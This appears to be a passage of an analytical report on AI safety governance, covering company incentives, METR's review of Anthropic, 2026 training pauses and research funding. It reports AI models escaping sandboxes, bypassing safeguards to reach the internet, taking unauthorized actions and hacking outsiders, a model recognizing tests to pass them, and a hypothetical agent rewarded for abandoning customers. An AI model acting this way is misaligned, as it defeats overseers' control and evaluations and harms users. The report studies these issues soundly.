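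The study leads to a fix only in the middle row. If the company pays nothing toward its customers' losses, even near certainty doesn't make the fix profitable. If it pays for all of them, a 30 percent chance already makes the fix profitable. In the last row, a study that cleared the agent would still save the company from spending $2 million unnecessarily. Real managers may also care about their customers or fear bad publicity, which would make them more willing to act than the table suggests.

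Courts could make companies pay, but few customers would sue over $100, and many would never know what had gone wrong. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he thinks safety also requires regulation. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone isn't enough because "the incentives do not line up".

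### An outside check on Anthropic

Companies also have some freedom in how they interpret evidence about their own models. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were strong. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

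METR is a good example of a critical audience in this review. It had access that the public lacked, and it could disagree with Anthropic's reasoning without disputing the conclusion. But the review covered catastrophic misalignment, so it offers no assurance about models that slowly make their users worse off.

An earlier episode shows why outside interpretation of models matters. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an objection by the critic Nathan Calvin to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders resulted from a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Interpretability could help settle such a dispute, because the dispute is about what the model was trying to do.

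Monitoring can speed up the response to a finding, since a company can decide in advance what to do after an alarm. Lindsey's December 2026 update on Anthropic's interpretability team reports that the company now runs monitors on its deployed models, based on tools that turn activations into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Someone must also decide what should set off an alarm. A monitor that looks for deception may never flag an AI support agent that gives up on customers because its training rewarded it for doing so.

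### Four pauses in training

Better evidence that findings change decisions comes from the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly interrupted their most advanced training.

| Date reported | Company | Decision | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training and moved resources to safety | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it |
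| Early September | Anthropic | Had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 |
| September | OpenAI | Delayed training of its most powerful models | An internal model had bypassed safeguards to reach the internet |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

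*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports the August pause, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's first pause. Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security standards before it could return to its old job. Such a rule makes it harder for managers to declare a problem solved just because they want their engineers back.

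The companies sometimes drew different conclusions from the risks they saw. In August, OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that its upcoming model Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had just said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training.

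The first three pauses followed events that were hard to overlook. A slow failure may never produce such an event, so the November decision is the more interesting precedent. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next model, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) concerns pretraining.

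Anthropic also began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that Anthropic now checks how major new algorithms affect alignment and monitorability before it trains models with them. That could matter for interpretability, since a company could reject a method that made its models harder to monitor.

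The reason for the delay is unclear. Amodei presented it as a decision to hold the company to a higher standard. METR had criticized the risk report six weeks earlier and had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Any of these may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't establish that they did.

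Anthropic delayed because it wanted more time to protect and align one very capable model, not in response to slow failure. The decision shows that a leading company will accept a delay without waiting for an accident, but not that it would give up revenue because its customers were gradually losing control of their affairs.

### Whether one company can afford to stop

Anthropic's earlier safety policy required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. Firstpost reported that the company removed this requirement in February 2026. Anthropic argued, in a statement quoted by PC Gamer, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

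Pausing shrinks a company's lead over its competitors. In his explanation of the delay, Amodei put the usual gap between American AI companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. OpenAI also reported that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

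Investors did not seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumors of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise is weak evidence that markets reward caution.

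Within hours of the announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions no competitor that delayed training in response, and neither do the reports by Nolan and ABC News. All of these reports appeared on the day of the announcement, too early to judge whether others would follow.

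Amodei (2026) expects less direct influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

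### When shared evidence helps

Shared evidence could make joint action easier if it convinces competitors that they face the same danger. Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to pause. If only one pauses, it loses 3 units and the other gains 3. Unless both pause, there is some chance of a disaster in which each loses 20 units. The table gives one company's expected result.

| Chance of disaster | This company | Other company pauses | Other company continues |
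|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pauses | 0 | −5 |
| 10% | Continues | +1 | −2 |
| 30% | Pauses | 0 | −9 |
| 30% | Continues | −3 | −6 |

If both companies believe the chance of a disaster is 10 percent, each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. If evidence persuades them that the chance is 30 percent, each prefers to pause as long as the other does too. Their preference changes at 15 percent, where the expected loss from a disaster equals the 3 units that a company gains by continuing alone. Even above 15 percent, a company that expects the other to continue will also continue, so they need a way to check on each other.

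In September, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". It has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. They could confirm that a company had stopped training, which doesn't require interpreting a model. Interpretability would be more useful earlier, for persuading each company that the danger is real.

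The argument is much weaker for slow failures, because the companies may bear little of the loss. If each company loses 2 units in the disaster instead of 20, a company that believes the chance is 30 percent still gains 2.4 by continuing alone. It would gain 1 even if it were certain of the disaster. Two support companies could share a study of their agents, agree on every result and both keep closing tickets, because most of the harm falls on their customers.

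Governments can change that calculation by making harmful choices more expensive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the AI industry should regulate itself when Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow. He argues that regulation shapes what markets reward. Letting companies coordinate could also weaken competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. An agreement among a few leading companies could therefore protect people from one danger while increasing the risk of concentrated power.

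Governments have begun to act, mostly on abrupt dangers. The White House has encouraged AI companies to accept embedded evaluators and has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments and independent tests, and to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

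These measures apply to companies that build the most advanced models. They could give researchers more time to examine a model before thousands of businesses use it. But they would not require the support company to find out whether its customers got help, or to change its agent's reward if they didn't.

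## Does research funding neglect slow and systemic risk?

If nothing requires the support company to find out whether its agent helps customers, outside researchers may have to. Some critics think too few researchers work on such questions. They say a large share of AI safety money and talent goes to interpretability, while little goes to harm that arises from institutions or from many systems interacting.

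Either half of this complaint could be true without the other. A small share of funding also does not prove neglect, because the risk may be small or the research unproductive. Research on slow failure is neglected only if the next researcher would achieve more by working on it than on something else.

### Counting researchers and papers

A September 2025 count of AI safety organizations found the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff in technical research. Organizations classed under interpretability had 122, or about a fifth. Those classed under multi-agent alignment had 11, and a group that studies how bad arrangements become permanent had 2.

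The classification is crude because it assigns each organization to only one category. All 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, while all 30 listed for Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous, although that company has an interpretability team. ACS, Kulveit's research group, is listed under "interdisciplinary" with 5 people.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field by research agenda instead. The reviewers went through a year of alignment papers and forum posts, but they spent only about two hours on each agenda and are not specialists in most of them. The table totals their figures and includes interpretability under white-box research.

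| Research | Agendas | Papers | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All white-box research | 14 | 202 | 384–934 |
| Reverse engineering of networks (part of the row above) | 1 | 33 | 100–200 |
| All multi-agent research | 6 | 62 | 40–65 |
| Alignment of institutions, economies and cultures (part of the row above) | 1 | 13 | 5–10 |

Of the papers that are not model evaluations, about a third are white-box research and about a tenth are multi-agent research. At most ten people work on the topic in the last row, which is the closest to gradual loss of control.

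The staff figures exaggerate the difference. Someone who works on three agendas may count three times, which inflates the white-box total most because that research is split into 14 agendas. White-box research has about three times as many papers as multi-agent research but 6 to 23 times as many people, so the paper counts are probably more reliable.

Whether a tenth of the papers is too little depends on the size of the risk. By Davidson's guess, if the only risks were misalignment, extreme concentration of power, and humanity as a whole losing power despite aligned AI, the last would make up about 5 percent of the total. A tenth of the papers would then be more than its share. But concentration of power is also largely a problem of institutions, and these two risks together would make up about half the total. Someone could therefore accept Davidson's guess and still think the field studies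 institutions too little.

### What the counts miss

Much of the best evidence on interacting systems comes from outside the AI safety field. Economists studied the pricing programs and the German petrol stations, and social scientists ran many of the experiments on feeds. A count of AI safety organizations leaves them out, so it understates the amount of research on systemic harm. The count may still correctly show that little of this research concerns the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

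Technical research is also only part of the field. The 2025 count included 489 full-time equivalents in non-technical organizations, such as policy institutes and advocacy groups. The person who made the count had estimated about 100 in 2022, so non-technical work appears to have grown about fivefold while technical research doubled, though some of the growth may reflect a more thorough search. The count also includes people who do not work on risks from advanced AI. A member of one institute listed with 25 people guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Many of the people who do work on these risks may focus on abrupt dangers, such as misuse.

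The count's largest omission is probably AI companies' internal spending. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in 2025, but in 2026 the company moved over six times as many people to security and safety work. Those transfers concerned the security and alignment of Anthropic's own models, so including them would probably make the share of work on slow failure look even smaller.

Funding is harder to trace than researcher numbers. The *Shallow review* names funders for most agendas but gives an amount for very few. Multi-agent research has backers, including the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Google DeepMind, but a list without amounts can't show whether they provide a tenth of what interpretability receives or a hundredth.

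Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about an acquisition or partnership. A company that understands its models better can improve its products. It has less to gain from learning that its whole industry is making people worse off, so philanthropists and governments may have to fund research into such harm.

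The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is one public funder that could. Its Alignment Project has published several research agendas. One of them, *Interpretability*, covers detecting lies, preparing for future models, changing a model's behavior through its internals, and finding the situations in which a model would behave badly. All four topics concern single models. One of the agenda's open questions would matter to the support company: whether a lie detector has found what the model believes or only what the model thinks a user believes. This is the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator. Other parts of the Alignment Project may cover interaction between systems, so we can't tell from this agenda how the institute divides its money.

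AI companies fund some research on society. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how AI affects people individually and collectively, and uses the results to change Claude's behavior. In March 2026, Anthropic published interviews with nearly 81,000 users about their hopes and fears for AI. Such a team could discover that people are slowly handing over decisions they would rather make themselves. But it mainly studies people who use Claude, so it would have trouble finding a customer who gave up on a support agent and never wrote again.

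### What interpretability teams now work on

In the introduction to his 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin wrote that interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many of them hoped to understand neural networks almost completely. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned to more practical problems.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the change at Google DeepMind. Progress toward near-complete understanding had disappointed the team, while newer models had begun to cheat on tasks and recognize tests, behaviors worth studying directly. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and at first measured success by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. It learned far more when it tried them on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good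 at suggesting unexpected explanations but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for. The team concluded that the technique did not justify the field's level of investment. Even so, more of the white-box papers in the *Shallow review* concerned sparse autoencoders and similar methods than any other agenda.

Nanda and colleagues now judge their work by "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. They warn that these tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimize for it. A lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions could score very well on such a test but still miss strategic deception.

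Their main example of useful work involves a failing proxy. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. This very simple white-box method showed that the test score no longer tracked how the model would behave in use.

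Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now favors research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research on how models think and generalize. One priority is to monitor misalignment that models do not put into words. OpenAI faces this problem too, having found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another priority is to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was thinking when it acted, and interpretability may help them find out.

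### Whether these programs would notice a slow failure

A short research horizon does not in itself rule out work on slow failure. If a tool were ready in six months, a company could still use it for many years. Eighteen monthly releases would also give researchers plenty of time to detect a drift, such as a support agent that gives up on customers a little sooner with each release.

More importantly, a team that investigates incidents needs an incident to begin, and the support agent may never cause one. Anthropic's research on how training shapes a model's alignment seems more promising, because it could help predict the effects of a reward for closing tickets before anyone releases the agent.

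Nanda describes three filters that the Google DeepMind team uses to choose problems. A problem must be on the critical path to advanced AI going well, suit the skills of interpretability researchers, and be possible to study on today's models. A probe for customers who gave up could pass all three. A study of whether companies close their telephone lines after adopting AI agents might pass the first, but economists would do it better and no experiment on a model could answer the question.

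These filters are sensible for a single team, but if every team uses similar ones, the field will favor questions that give quick, measurable feedback. Slow failure will then get less attention, for the same reason that institutions overlook it. Christiano's worry about optimizing what people can measure applies to research too.

Nanda says that interpretability will not solve safety by itself. If he is right, somebody else has to cover the problems that his filters exclude.

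### Segerie's case against so much interpretability

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) argues that the AI safety field had concentrated too heavily on interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final research projects at ARENA, an AI safety training program, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie, who taught interpretability, admitted that he had steered too many students toward it, but he was less sure that senior researchers were focusing on it too much.

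His main objection was that interpretability takes effort away from more useful work. He thought that people could probably achieve almost anything they hoped to do with interpretability better by other means. He also argued that enough coordination between companies and governments would prevent a catastrophe, but that even a complete understanding of models would not. He quoted a dilemma from Shah about audits. If an audit finds that a model is safe, releasing it without the audit would have been fine too. If the audit finds that the model is dangerous, its developer holds it back and a less careful developer causes the disaster instead. Similarly, if the support company withdrew its agent, its customers might move to a rival with a worse one.

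Shah's dilemma is too simple, because a developer that finds a flaw can often fix it and share the finding. Some of Segerie's evidence is also out of date. He noted that nobody was publicly known to have used an interpretability technique in production on a leading model, but Anthropic now runs monitors based on such techniques. His claim that simpler methods work better has held up in some cases, such as the detector that caught cheating from features of the finished files, but not in others, such as the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

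Most of Segerie's alternatives did not address slow failure either. He recommended technical work to help governments audit and license AI systems, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, public outreach, and a body for AI risk modeled on the UN's climate panel. He wanted to slow AI development until people were ready for it. He later explained that he had chosen interpretability partly because it was a narrow target for practicing his writing, and that he was more concerned about how little funding governance received compared with alignment. His post therefore supports the claim that interpretability attracted too many newcomers more strongly than the claim that those newcomers should have worked on slow failure.

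He has since become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering models, but has not changed his mind about the field's priorities. His first reason looks weaker now that Google DeepMind's team thinks the field invested too much in sparse autoencoders.

### The replies

Someone who had run ARENA objected that its final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and did not have to be about safety. Trainees chose interpretability largely because they had spent their time around people who did it. This makes the 14 projects weaker evidence about careers, but it also suggests how an imbalance could sustain itself, since new researchers take up what the people around them already do, and few of those people study institutions.

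A second reply is that nobody can judge fundamental research by its expected uses. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a response to Segerie, compares the field to physics in the early 20th century, when researchers were finding many new ways to study atoms but didn't yet know which findings were fundamental. This argument may be a good reason to keep funding interpretability, but it applies at least as well to research on slow failure, which is at an earlier stage. The response to Segerie also grants that its arguments don't show interpretability to be more important than coordination or politics. It defends "some amount" of fundamental research but doesn't specify how much is enough.

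In 2023, the hardest objection for Segerie to answer was that the alternatives to interpretability were too vague. One critic wrote that so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw nothing else as promising, and that most research on coordination was shallow. That objection is less convincing today. Researchers have since put teams of agents in charge of a simulated clinic, fined AI firms for dividing a market, and reordered the feeds of real people on X. All of these experiments produced clear measurements, and several found a remedy that worked. Research on how systems interact can therefore provide feedback as good as that in interpretability.

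No experiment can yet test the most ambitious claims, such as those about whether a government will keep listening to its citizens once it no longer needs their taxes or labor. Researchers could study rentier states, or track how officials' decisions change as ministries automate, but the answers would come slowly and other explanations would be hard to rule out. A funder who demands quick results will probably pay for the experiments with agents instead of these studies.

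The remaining reply is comparative advantage, since the two kinds of work may need different skills, as Duvenaud noted. This justifies the choices of existing teams much better than those of funders, who can hire people with other skills.

### Where one more researcher would help most

A simple calculation shows how these replies affect the charge of neglect. Suppose that a field's progress depends on its proportional growth, so that going from 50 to 100 researchers helps as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The gain from adding one researcher is then approximately

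gain = *k* / *n*

where *n* is the number of researchers the field already has and *k* measures how promising the field is, including both how important its problems are and how easily researchers can make progress on them.

Suppose 600 people work on interpretability and 50 on systemic risk, roughly the middle of the ranges in the *Shallow review*. Suppose also that a newcomer would be equally productive in either field, while an experienced interpretability researcher would be a fifth as productive after switching. Each value in the table is what one more person would achieve in systemic research divided by what they would achieve in interpretability, so a value above 1 favors systemic research.

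| Promise of systemic research compared with interpretability | Newcomer | Experienced interpretability researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12 | 2.4 |
| A quarter | 3 | 0.6 |
| A tenth | 1.2 | 0.24 |

A newcomer should choose systemic research in every row, but an experienced researcher should switch only if systemic research is at least 42 percent as promising as interpretability. On these figures, the choices of trainees at programs such as ARENA matter more than those of established interpretability teams.

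The result depends heavily on the staff figures. If interpretability has only three times as many researchers as systemic research, as the papers suggest, every number in the table falls to a quarter. A newcomer should then choose systemic research only if it is at least a third as promising as interpretability. A field of 50 people also can't supervise hundreds of newcomers at once, so even a funder who accepts the first row would have to expand the field gradually.

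Funders could grow the field faster by paying economists, sociologists and political scientists to study AI. These researchers already know how to investigate markets and institutions, and few of them would otherwise work on interpretability.
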